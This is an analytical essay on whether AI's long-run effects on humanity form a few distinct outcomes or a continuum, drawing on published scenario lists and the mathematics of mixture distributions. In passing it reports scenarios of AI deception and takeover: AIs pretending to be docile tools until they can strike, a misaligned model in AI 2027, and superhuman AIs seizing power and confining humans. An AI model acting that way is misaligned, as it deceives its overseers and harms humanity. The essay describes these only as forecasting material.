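# Do AI's long-run effects on humanity fall into a few distinct outcomes or along a continuum?

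## What "discrete" and "continuous" mean for AI futures

People who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on humanity disagree about how good or bad the future will be, and about whether the possible outcomes are distinct or form a continuum. Some describe a few very different outcomes, usually including human extinction and something close to utopia. Others expect a continuous range of futures, with most of the probability on mixed results. *Future of generative AI*, an article in The Week, is a popular version of this milder view. It cites the complaint that AI debates usually end in either doom or utopia, and suggests that the outcome will probably be "somewhere in between".

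Whether the possible outcomes are discrete or continuous affects what we should do. If there are only two, it makes sense to focus almost entirely on raising the odds of the good one. If they fall along a continuum, making a mediocre future ten percent better also has some value.

Lovre's undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* compares a bimodal (two-peaked) distribution with one concentrated in the middle. The bimodal one comes from a deliberately simplified version of a story common on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. In this story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI fairly soon. If people have solved the alignment problem (roughly, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and applied the solution, the result is more or less utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. On a graph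 of the probability of each possible value of the future, from 0% to 100%, this story produces a sharp peak at each end with very little between. Lovre doesn't attribute the story to any prominent LessWrong writer; it is what keeps circulating after the details are lost. Lovre puts most of the probability in the middle, expecting the future to remain a compromise between many parties, as the present is.

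Lovre gives four reasons, briefly and without numbers:

- The climb towards an AI that could permanently disempower humanity will be gradual, and weaker AIs will already have changed the world by then, on balance making it more resilient.
- AI abilities are uneven, so there can be superhuman AI mathematicians and scientists that are not superhuman at other things.
- Alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity will probably not pursue something as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and then act on that).
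- People will find it easier to trade with AIs than many expect.

Easy alignment alone would move probability from the peak at 0% to the peak at 100%, without adding any to the middle. Lovre's doubt that anybody will aim that high lowers the upper peak. A gradual climb adds probability to the middle only if several parties remain at the end of it. Someone who expects a slow climb and then a single winner who takes everything can still predict two peaks, but at a later date.

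### Outcomes, trajectories and densities

An outcome is the factual state of the world at a stated date or in the long run, including how many people are alive, who controls the armies, and what a typical household earns. Whether that state is good or bad is a separate judgment. A trajectory is the whole path of civilization over time, and an outcome is one point on that path or its end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes several ways to draw a trajectory. It can be a path through a space with many dimensions (technological capacity, coordination, wisdom), a graph of just one of those dimensions over time, or a graph of how much value humanity achieves at each moment. Ord prefers the last, because the area under it is the total value of the future.

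A probability density takes slightly longer to explain. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, scores each from 0 to 100 for value, and sorts them into five bins. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Score | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 45 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 45 |
| Forecaster B | 8 | 22 | 40 | 22 | 8 |
| Forecaster C | 18 | 25 | 14 | 25 | 18 |

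As the bins get narrower and the number of imagined futures grows, the row of piles turns into a smooth curve called the density. The area under any stretch of the curve is the probability that the future lands in that stretch. A peak is a point where the curve is higher than at the points around it. A cluster is a region that holds much of the probability and is separated from any other cluster by a region that holds little. Forecaster A has two peaks and two clusters. Forecaster C also has two peaks, but 14 futures in 100 sit in the dip between them and the slopes are gentle, so they hardly count as two separate clusters. There are several competing rules for how deep the dip must be. All three forecasters have the same average, 50, so asking people how good they expect the future to be on average would not show which forecaster they resemble.

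### Four claims that people run together

"AI futures are discrete" can mean at least four things:

- dynamics: the world has only a few stable end states;
- value: futures are worth either almost everything or almost nothing;
- credence: a forecaster's probabilities have several peaks;
- description: a few labels are a convenient way to talk.

Any of these can be true without the others.

The claim that outcomes are dynamically discrete means that civilization will settle into one of a few stable states, as a marble on a landscape with two bowls rolls to the bottom of one or the other. Small differences in the starting point fade, and only the choice of bowl lasts. (People often call any such fork a bifurcation, but strictly the word means a change in the number or stability of the resting places themselves.) If the only two lasting outcomes were a world federation and a permanent standoff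 between two blocs, and people lived about equally well under both, there would be two end states but only one cluster of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, Forethought, 2026) considers a starker case, in which one dictator rules a permanently stable global regime. The political form is fixed, but the value of the resulting society could lie anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

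Part of the confusion comes from drawing dynamics and value on one graph. *Past and future trajectory changes* (N N, 2022), a forum post, plots how well humanity chooses on the horizontal axis and how much value results on the vertical axis. If extinction and utopia are the only two long-run equilibria, the curve is a step that jumps from near zero to near the maximum. If extinction is unlikely and the quality of the future varies a lot with people's choices, the curve is a slope. Either curve can be turned into a probability distribution over value by assuming that every level of choosing well is equally likely. A step at the halfway mark then puts half the probability at the bottom and half at the top, whereas a straight slope spreads it evenly. In general, probability is concentrated at the values where the curve is flat and sparse where it is steep.

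A commenter on the post said their own view was close to the step, but for a different reason. They expect many possible equilibria that are neither extinction nor utopia, nearly all of them worth about zero compared with the best possible future. Their example is a society that tries hard to make great lives for all sentient beings but wrongly decides to stay biological, when digital minds could have got perhaps a thousand times more out of the same resources. N N doubted that a universe full of happy biological beings would be worth 0.0% of the digital alternative, even granting that staying biological was a mistake. Their disagreement is about value, since they could agree on every fact about that universe.

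Saying that a future is worth "almost nothing" requires a scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set near-term extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future, one as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, at 1. They define other values by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and near-term extinction.

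On a scale like this, a smooth range of facts can produce all-or-nothing value. Suppose the share of important decisions made by people rather than machines could settle anywhere from none to all, with every share equally likely. For someone who thinks a future is nearly perfect if people make more than half the decisions and worthless otherwise, the distribution of value has two spikes, even though the distribution of shares is flat. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. A fussy person and an easygoing person can therefore agree on how likely each share is and still draw quite different curves for value.

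They also offer a toy model that doesn't depend on any single threshold. Let the value of the future be the product of several independent factors (happiness, autonomy, diversity and so on), each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03, because one low factor is enough to make the product low. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, against about 0.48 for one at the 99.9th. The model's density has a single peak next to zero and a long thin tail towards the top, rather than Lovre's two peaks. So the claim that most futures lose most of the value is weaker than the claim that futures fall into two clusters, which is closer to the thesis that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy.

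A future valued "near zero" can also be good, because its value is measured against the best feasible future. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than the world today, and its joy and discovery would be real.

Credence describes the state of somebody's knowledge. A person who hasn't looked at a coin that has already landed under a cup still gives 50% to each side. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work as well as people can, also depend on what the forecaster knows. One respondent to the forum question *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* called their own forecast "bumpy" because they saw two possibilities. Either ordinary progress in deep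 learning produces AGI, which makes a bump within the next two decades, or the field hits a big roadblock and needs a major scientific breakthrough, which could come at any time. The bump reflects the respondent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is right and isn't evidence about whether AI leads to stable end states.

Conversely, a forecaster may be sure that the share of income going to workers, for example, will settle at one of exactly two values, but have little idea what those values are. Averaged over all the values she considers possible, her probabilities can form one wide hump. A very uncertain forecast can also have either one hump or two. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, said he had "very wide error bars". He would not have been surprised if language models beat human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if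 five years brought only normal improvement. Whether that forecast has one broad hump or two narrow ones depends on how surprised he would be by something halfway.

Probability can also be distributed differently from value across possible futures. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, if only a small fraction of possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, it doesn't follow that humanity will probably miss them, because the odds depend on whether anyone is aiming for them and how well.

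Discrete categories can also be a convenient way to describe a continuum. Clothing shops sell small, medium and large, even though human height has no gaps at the boundaries between sizes. Lists of AI futures may divide a continuum in the same way. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, describes three kinds of future that have dominated speculation, while *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five. *60+ Possible Futures* promises to add any scenario that does not substantially overlap with the others and seems at least 0.01% likely. If that threshold were 5%, the list would have to shrink to at most 20 entries, because the probabilities of non-overlapping futures cannot add up to more than 100%.

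Statisticians have long argued about this in other fields. According to Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, "cluster" has no agreed definition because people group things for different purposes. Some want to discover a real structure (Hennig calls these aims "realist"), and others want to split up the data for practical reasons ("constructive" aims). Even a real category need not show up as a cluster in a given set of measurements. For example, Hennig notes that male and female are meaningful categories, but men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not differ noticeably. Likewise, the distinction between "AI takeover" and "no takeover" could be real even if neither household income nor happiness splits into two groups.

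### Which date, and which quantity

Whether outcomes are discrete or continuous can also depend on the date. In the earlier example with two political bowls, the world may still be moving between arrangements in 2040, so a forecaster should spread her probabilities over many halfway arrangements. By 2200 it has settled in one bowl, and the halfway arrangements are gone. But if a rare shock can move it from one bowl to the other, it may spend a good deal of time in both over a hundred thousand years. The distribution of a measure that adds up all those years, as Ord's does, then drifts back towards a single peak, even if life is much better in one bowl than in the other. Ord's framework also includes an extreme case, because it considers only futures of finite length to avoid infinite sums. Every trajectory therefore has the same final outcome, the end of humanity, though the area under the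 curve before then varies enormously.

Then there is the choice of what to measure. Survival is a yes-or-no matter for the species, so any forecast of it has two possible results, however gradual the underlying processes are. Income, by contrast, can take any value in a wide range, though it may still bunch up. Control and welfare can come apart: Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 scenarios on a chart with human control along one axis and wellbeing along the other, and finds that most of them involve giving up control. A crowd at the low end of control leaves open how those scenarios are spread in wellbeing. (And a crowd of dots counts scenarios that somebody thought of, which is not the same as probability.)

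*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the probability estimates of Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points, and things like more destructive war or terrorism account for the other 9. He also gives a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Takeover and the other deaths make up 31 of the 46 points, and the remaining 15 cover futures that have gone permanently wrong without a takeover or mass death. His probability of disaster therefore rises from 20% to 46% if disaster includes any irreversible damage to humanity's future, rather than only the death of most humans.

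Whether a distribution has one peak or two can depend on the scale used to plot it. A commenter quoted in *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are* objected to reading two peaks into a poll about AI doom, arguing that the natural scale for probabilities is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100% out to infinity, so the outermost answer boxes in a poll cover a much wider range of log-odds than the middle ones and should collect more answers when opinion is widely spread. Suppose opinions form a single bell curve in log-odds, centered on even odds, with a standard deviation (a measure of width) of 3. Then about 23% of respondents give doom less than a 10% chance, another 23% give it more than 90%, and only about 5% answer between 45% and 55%, so the same opinions have two peaks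 when plotted as ordinary percentages.

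## How scenario lists divide the future

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to some open questions about how hard computation is. Aaronson and Barak wrote *Five Worlds of AI* in 2023 because nobody had done the same for AI, so they settled on the number five before they chose the worlds. They get five worlds from three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether AI fizzles, and if it does, they ask nothing further. If it doesn't, the second is whether civilization will recognizably continue, and the third is whether the result is good, whatever the answer to the second.

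- AI-Fizzle: AI runs out of steam and ends up like nuclear power, useful but a disappointment to anyone who remembers the early hopes.
- Futurama: AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution did, people still use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good.
- AI-Dystopia: the technology is much the same as in Futurama, but it brings mass surveillance, lost jobs and rulers who no longer need people to carry out their orders.
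- Singularia: AIs that improve themselves without human help treat us like benevolent gods.
- Paperclipalypse: equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to humanity, which dies out.

Whether AI fizzles and whether civilization continues are roughly questions of fact, but whether the result is good is a value judgment. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people could call a future Futurama while others called the same one AI-Dystopia. People already disagree in this way about industrial civilization. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the cyborgs were, Aaronson replied that they probably belonged in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how you feel about being a cyborg.

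Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so exactly one of them has been true all along. Aaronson and Barak don't claim this about their worlds. They picked extreme cases, didn't try to cover everything, and say that we could end up in a mixture, in something not on the list, or in one world after another. In the comments, Aaronson went further and asked a skeptical reader to concede that the worlds are points on a continuum, because a sufficiently extreme Futurama is in effect Singularia, and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is in effect Paperclipalypse. The reader conceded only that the two bad worlds might feel alike to somebody without power, and said that preventing one takes completely different work from preventing the other. That difference is a decent reason to keep two labels even if there is no sharp boundary between the worlds.

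*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rests on many more yes-or-no questions. It has five scenarios with two endings each, arranged by how fast AI improves and whether a single actor dominates its development. The think tank started with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important and more or less independent, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of the rest.

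Nine two-way switches can be set in 512 combinations. The team discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by judging two or three switches at a time. They grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which they thought was as many as readers could take in.

Because these factors have only two settings, an AI that makes research 2.9 times as fast is grouped with one that doesn't help at all, while an eleven-month lead and a thirteen-month lead fall into different categories. The team also left out some possibilities for reasons other than probability. They considered it plausible that powerful models could be free to download without anyone misusing them on a large scale, but they wrote no such scenario because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. The number of endings also depended partly on who reviewed the draft. In the early version, the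 arms race between the US and China led to acute conflict. The published version adds a long standoff, which outside experts had argued was also possible.

Some of the numbers behind the five scenarios vary gradually rather than falling into five distinct groups. The team assumed that the computing power of the largest training runs would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario, 3-fold in the next, 3.25-fold in two others and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

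### Dividing a scale into bands

Other scenario lists divide a continuum into ranges. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take a person hours; if it slows, tasks that take hours or days; if it continues, tasks that take up to about a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all respects.

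The four scenarios divide futures by capability alone, so a world in which AI accelerates and everybody thrives falls in the same class as one in which it accelerates and everybody dies. The paper also describes eight variants, from AI as a narrow tool to superintelligence, including some with uneven abilities, such as an AI that works well only in digital settings. It could not rule out any of the four scenarios on the evidence available up to October 2025, and it describes the result as a plausible range from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people. Likely outcomes could cluster around any number of points within that range.

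A chart can look much more discrete than the estimates behind it. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr plot US output per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 in four ways. One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade. A third rises steeply as machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, and the last shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr call the two extreme lines hypothetical and see little evidence for giving them much weight. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes four futures in its text. The headline presumably counts three because the two middle lines are so close together.

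The chart has a wide blank space between that middle pair and the line that shoots upwards. But Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs that has a median of 1.5 points and a top of 3. If the extra growth went straight into income, 0.3 points for ten years would make people about 3% richer than the trend would, 1.5 points about 16% richer, and 3 points about 34% richer. The article contains the numbers needed to draw lines for the two higher figures, which would have filled some of the blank space.

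Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, look much further ahead, to a million or a trillion years from now. They sort trajectories into four classes, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted long-run futures into four families:

- status quo: civilization stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe: some event does it significant harm;
- technological transformation: a radical breakthrough puts it on a different course;
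- astronomical: it expands beyond Earth.

They think a future outside all four classes is unlikely, but that one future can belong to several. They also call the boundary of the status quo class fuzzy, because "status quo" could mean that the world stays in its present state or that its present trends continue, and those trends can change the present state. For example, people have extrapolated the steady improvement of computer chips to predict that AI will radically transform the world. The vertical axis of their graphs represents only a general idea of civilization's size, and they warn that graphs of average wellbeing or inequality might have different curves.

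One of their illustrations, of when the survivors of a catastrophe might farm again, is both discrete and continuous. It has a block of probability on never losing agriculture, another on never recovering it, and a smooth curve between them for the date of recovery. Many forecasts of AI's long-run effects could have this form, with a block of probability on extinction and a continuous spread over all other outcomes.

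The lists also disagree about which futures belong together. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, superhuman AIs seize power in 2032 and hand it to a successor that they have designed together. The successor sets aside safe zones with a combined area the size of North America, where people live healthy, comfortable and rather pointless lives, and by 2196 only 220 million of them are left. Meanwhile it has colonized hundreds of star systems. For Baum and colleagues this would be a catastrophe and a technological transformation, and an astronomical trajectory too, since they count any civilization that traces back to today's population, even one led by machines. On Aaronson and Barak's questions, civilization has not recognizably continued, so the choice is between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and neither fits. (One commenter had proposed a sixth world, "Suffocalypse", for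 AIs that care enough to keep people alive without sharing their values, though the examples were a good deal nastier than this.)

### One story with two endings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, tells a single detailed story instead of dividing up the possible futures. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits into two endings late on, after OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the model down and things turn out fairly well. In the "race" ending, it presses on and humanity dies out. The authors present this as one of many possible futures. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and are not recommending either course.

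In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as something like their mode, and add that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Both can be true. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years. The most likely year is 2027, but her probabilities don't add up to 50% until the end of 2030. This kind of mode is a peak in the distribution of dates, so we can't infer from it whether good and bad endings form separate peaks, or how much probability lies between them.

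*AI 2027*'s authors found the slowdown ending harder to write because they were trying to steer a difficult situation towards a good outcome, which they had not done in the race ending. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and the slowdown an exercise in hope. A reader who agrees would put nearly all her probability on the race ending, even though the scenario offers two.

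AI Futures Project has since added another branch. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind and changes what happens once the company knows about Agent-4. These two changes were enough to produce a new story. Further changes would produce more, and some would presumably end somewhere between the original two endings.

### Similar worlds, different endings

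Daniel Paleka, commenting on Aaronson and Barak's post, objected that they had sorted worlds by outcome and then described each category by its most typical member. The categories look well separated because their typical members are far apart. But two almost identical worlds, differing perhaps in one decision by one person, might end up in different categories. He concluded that the list gives nobody information to act on.

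The point about near-identical worlds seems right, and the post contains an example. In Paperclipalypse, AIs that aren't yet strong enough to win may wait, pretending to be the docile tools that AIs really are in Futurama. Until they strike, the two worlds could look the same to the people living in them.

But this is an objection to clean separation among causes, and the outcomes could still be separate. Raindrops that land a meter apart, on opposite sides of a mountain ridge, may run to different oceans. We should expect such extreme sensitivity to small differences near the boundary between two attractors (states towards which a system moves from a range of starting points). So someone who believes in a few distinct end states can accept everything Paleka says about causes, and *AI 2027*, where so much depends on one decision, roughly fits this view. Paleka's remark about typical members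 is the one that matters for outcomes, because anyone can choose examples that are far apart, whether or not there is anything between them.

His conclusion that the list is useless for decisions seems too strong, since Aaronson and Barak draw policy advice from it. They think regulation hardly matters if AI fizzles. If we are heading for Futurama, they want antitrust and open-science rules to keep the world from sliding into AI-Dystopia. They consider regulation superfluous if Singularia is coming, and think anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced halt might be futile if Paperclipalypse is. But to follow this advice, someone has to know which world is coming, and worlds that look alike today may need opposite policies.

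### What scenarios are for

The usual defense of scenario lists is that they were never meant to be probability distributions. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, from a slow burn to a take-off. Civil servants are meant to imagine a policy in each one and ask where it would fail and what it had assumed. For this reason, the scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do in response. The report says that the scenarios aren't predictions or mutually exclusive, that the real future will contain elements of each, and that likelihoods are outside its scope. It also argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities won't remove the uncertainty.

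Aaronson and Barak make the more modest case that writing the assumptions down gives people something definite to argue about. *AI 2027* similarly uses concrete detail because claims about the future are so often vague. Both seem to have a point, since a claim like "by this month, this company's model can do this job" is much easier to prove wrong than "AI will be disruptive."

Choosing extreme cases makes sense when the aim is to test plans. An engineer tests a bridge against the heaviest trucks and the strongest wind, even though they rarely occur together. But a plan can pass at both extremes and fail in the middle. For example, a law that pays everyone an income once machines do nearly all the work would be fine if either very few people or almost everyone lost their jobs, but if 15% of workers lost theirs, it would never take effect. A planner who tested the law only against a slow burn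 and a take-off would miss this failure.

### Why a list can't show that futures cluster

The Government Office for Science is unusually open about how it chose its original 2023 scenarios. It began with five big uncertainties and took two extreme outcomes for each, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 update also has five scenarios, though its six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, make 15,625 combinations.

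Suppose a thousand possible futures are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, and we choose the five that differ most from one another. We get futures at about 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If the thousand futures instead sit in five tight bunches around those points, choosing the same way gives us practically the same list. The list is therefore no evidence for either distribution.

The number of entries tells us equally little. Aaronson and Barak have five because Impagliazzo had five, and the Centre for Future Generations stopped at ten endings for the sake of its readers. A list also gives one entry to each kind of future, however probable it is. (One commenter worried that readers of the Five Worlds would assume 20% for each.)

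The Centre for Future Generations, Hobbs and colleagues and the Government Office for Science agree to some extent on where to divide the future, since all three divide it by how fast AI improves. Their agreement would be more interesting if they had worked separately. Hobbs, Docherty, Kokotajlo and Lifland all contributed to the Centre's scenarios, and the Centre's team also took early cues from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The team then saw the British government's 2023 scenarios, which were built in the same way, as support for its method.

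Even full agreement among independent writers would show only that the speed of progress matters, not that intermediate speeds are unlikely. Futures form distinct clusters only if the ones in between are unlikely, so we would need to know how probable those are. Aaronson and Barak, the Centre for Future Generations, Hobbs and colleagues, and the Government Office for Science all chose not to give probabilities even for the scenarios they listed.

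## When a probability distribution has separate clusters

Suppose a forecaster does give probabilities for the futures in between. The number of clusters still need not match the number of distinct causes. If everything depends on whether alignment is easy or hard, for example, the futures from both cases can easily form a single peak. A single cause can also produce two peaks.

### Two causes, one peak

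A hypothetical forecaster is predicting the share of national income that will go to workers in 2100. She gives even odds to two hypotheses. If machines can do nearly every job by then, she expects a share of about 30%, and if many jobs still need people, about 45%. Under each hypothesis, her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 percentage points. Her overall forecast is a mixture, the average of the two curves. It has a single peak at 37.5%, which is not the most likely share under either hypothesis.

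Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give a short proof of the rule behind this, which goes back at least to 1904. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same σ has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2σ apart. A bell curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one σ of its mean, and upwards, like the side of a bowl, further out. By symmetry, the mixture has either a peak or a dip halfway between the two means. If the means are less than 2σ apart, the halfway point is within σ of both, so both curves are dome-shaped there and their sum has a peak. If the means are further apart than that, both curves are bowl-shaped at the halfway point and the sum has a dip. (The proof also relies on the fact that two bell curves on a line never add up to more than two peaks.)

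The combined heights of young men and women have a single peak in the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, although textbooks often use men's and women's heights as an example of two peaks. The men average 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. With those standard deviations, the averages would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks, and they are 5.2 inches apart.

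A 1975 photograph of Penn State students lined up by height, the textbook example of a distribution with two clusters, does show two clear peaks. But two bell curves with the averages and spreads of that class's men and women would combine into a single peak. Part of the explanation for the second peak seems to be that students an inch or two short of six feet tend to report their height as six feet. Chance also matters, since a similar photograph from 1914 appears to have two peaks even though all 175 students in it were men. A small poll about AI could easily have a second peak by chance too, and statisticians have tests for whether such peaks are real.

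The forecaster's distribution has two peaks only if her two means are more than 20 points apart, and just above that distance the dip between the peaks is very slight. If she moves the means to 25% and 55%, which are 3σ apart, the curve halfway between them is about 36% lower than at the peaks, which looks like a serious gap on a graph. But shares between 35% and 45% still have a probability of about 14%, compared with about 19% for the ten points around each mean.

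With unequal odds, the means usually have to be further apart. According to Schilling and colleagues, a 30–70 mixture with equal spreads needs a gap of about 2.7σ. But once the gap is large, even a very improbable hypothesis gets its own peak. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives the exact range of odds that produces two peaks at each distance, which at 4σ is about 1.3% to 98.7%. So a hypothesis that a forecaster gives only a 2% chance can still have its own peak, although a region with 2% of the probability is hardly a cluster.

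A distribution can have different numbers of causes, peaks and clusters. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example that mixes five normal distributions with different weights, their means spaced 2.5σ apart. The mixture has three peaks, but a thousand random draws from it look like one cluster.

A distribution can even have more peaks than causes if we describe each future by two quantities instead of one. In *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017) combine two bell-shaped hills, one long and narrow from east to west and the other from north to south. Each hill has its own peak, and their heights add up where they cross, which creates a third peak about a quarter higher than the other two. One hypothesis about AI might allow only a fairly narrow range of human wellbeing but a wide range of human control, while another does the reverse.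 The most likely combination of wellbeing and control could then be one that is not the most likely under either hypothesis.

### One cause, two peaks

Now suppose that only one thing matters. Let X be the margin by which the effort people put into AI safety exceeds the difficulty of the problem, so that a negative X means they fell short. Let V be the share of important decisions that people still make in the long run, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and suppose that it depends on the margin through an S-shaped curve:

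V = 1/(1 + e^(−X))

A margin of 0 gives V = 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. The forecaster's uncertainty about the margin is a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She has no second hypothesis, and V doesn't jump at any threshold.

To find the peaks of V we need its density. A small stretch of margins around x carries its probability to a small stretch of outcomes around v, and the S-curve's slope there, v(1 − v), is the ratio of the two lengths. So the density of V at v is the density of X at x divided by v(1 − v). Leaving out a constant, this is

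e^(−x²/(2σ²)) / (v(1 − v)), where x = ln(v/(1 − v)).

At a peak or a dip, the slope of this density is zero. Differentiating its logarithm and setting the result to zero gives

ln(v/(1 − v)) = σ²(2v − 1).

The left side is x, and the 2v − 1 on the right equals tanh(x/2), which rises from −1 to 1, most steeply around zero, and levels off at both ends. The equation is therefore x = σ² tanh(x/2), and its solutions are the points where a straight line with slope 1 through the origin meets the curve σ² tanh(x/2). They always meet at x = 0, where the curve has slope σ²/2. If σ² is 2 or less, the curve is no steeper than the line at zero and flattens from there, so they never meet again, and V has one peak, at 0.5. If σ² is more than 2, the curve rises above the line just to the right of zero and then levels off, so the line crosses it once more on the right and, by symmetry, once on the left. The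 two outer crossings are peaks and x = 0 is a dip. V therefore has two peaks exactly when σ² > 2, or when σ is more than about 1.41.

The peaks appear because the S-curve is nearly flat at both ends. Every margin above 4.6 gives a V between 0.99 and 1, so a wide range of margins produces nearly the same outcome.

| Spread of the margin, σ | Peaks of V | Probability that V is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
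|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.0001 and 0.9999 | 54% |
| 10 | practically 0 and 1 | 17% |

In the row for σ = 3, more than half of the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the curve peaks at the extremes. The peaks are about 22 times as high as the curve at 0.5, but they are so narrow that the outcomes within 0.001 of either end have a probability of only about 1% each. Anyone looking at the graph would probably conclude, wrongly, that people end up making either all the decisions or none. Reporting only the peaks would therefore be badly misleading, so we also need to state how much probability lies between them. At σ = 10, the probability does cluster around the peaks.

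An optimistic forecaster's distribution can also have two peaks. With σ = 3 and a mean margin of 4.6, she sees about a 50% chance that people keep more than 99% of the decisions. Her density still has a small second peak at a share near 0.016, though she sees only about a 1% chance that the share is below 0.1.

Two forecasters can draw the same graph of V's density and still disagree about what a bit of additional safety work would achieve. If we multiply X by k in the formula for V, a larger k makes the S-curve steeper, but the density depends only on k times σ. So a forecaster who believes the curve is steep and knows the margin fairly well can arrive at the same density as one who believes the curve is gentle and has little idea of the margin. The same extra effort moves V much further on the steep curve.

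Ecologists have run into this problem. To estimate how likely a species is to live at a given site, they often start from a very wide bell curve for the log-odds, to assume as little as possible. Northrup and Gerber (2018), in *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, point out that when the log-odds are converted to probabilities, this assumption has two strong peaks, at "almost certainly absent" and "almost certainly present". In data on gray jays in Oregon, the apparent effect of mature forest on where the birds live was clear under the narrower starting curves but not under the widest. *Inferring species richness using multispecies occupancy modeling* describes a standard deviation of 31 as a common choice. Before any data are considered, this gives only about a 6% chance that the probability of the species being present is between 0.1 and 0.9.

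The same thing could happen to an AI forecaster who says she has no idea how hard alignment is and so gives the margin a very wide spread. If she then runs the margin through an S-curve, her forecast will put nearly all the probability near the two extremes. Those two peaks come from how she expressed her ignorance, and she may well not believe them.

### U-shapes, humps and negative values

Beta distributions are a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The symmetrical ones all have a mean of 0.5, and a single number sets their shape. When that number is below 1, the curve is a U that peaks at the two ends. At 1 it is flat, and above 1 it has a hump in the middle. The probability of a value between 0.1 and 0.9 is 94% when the number is 2, 80% when it is 1, 59% when it is 0.5 and 19% when it is 0.1.

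The 0.5 case, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), is much like the S-curve with σ = 3. Its density rises without limit towards both ends, but most of the probability is still in the middle. A forecaster with a U-shaped distribution may therefore either expect a mixed future or think one very unlikely.

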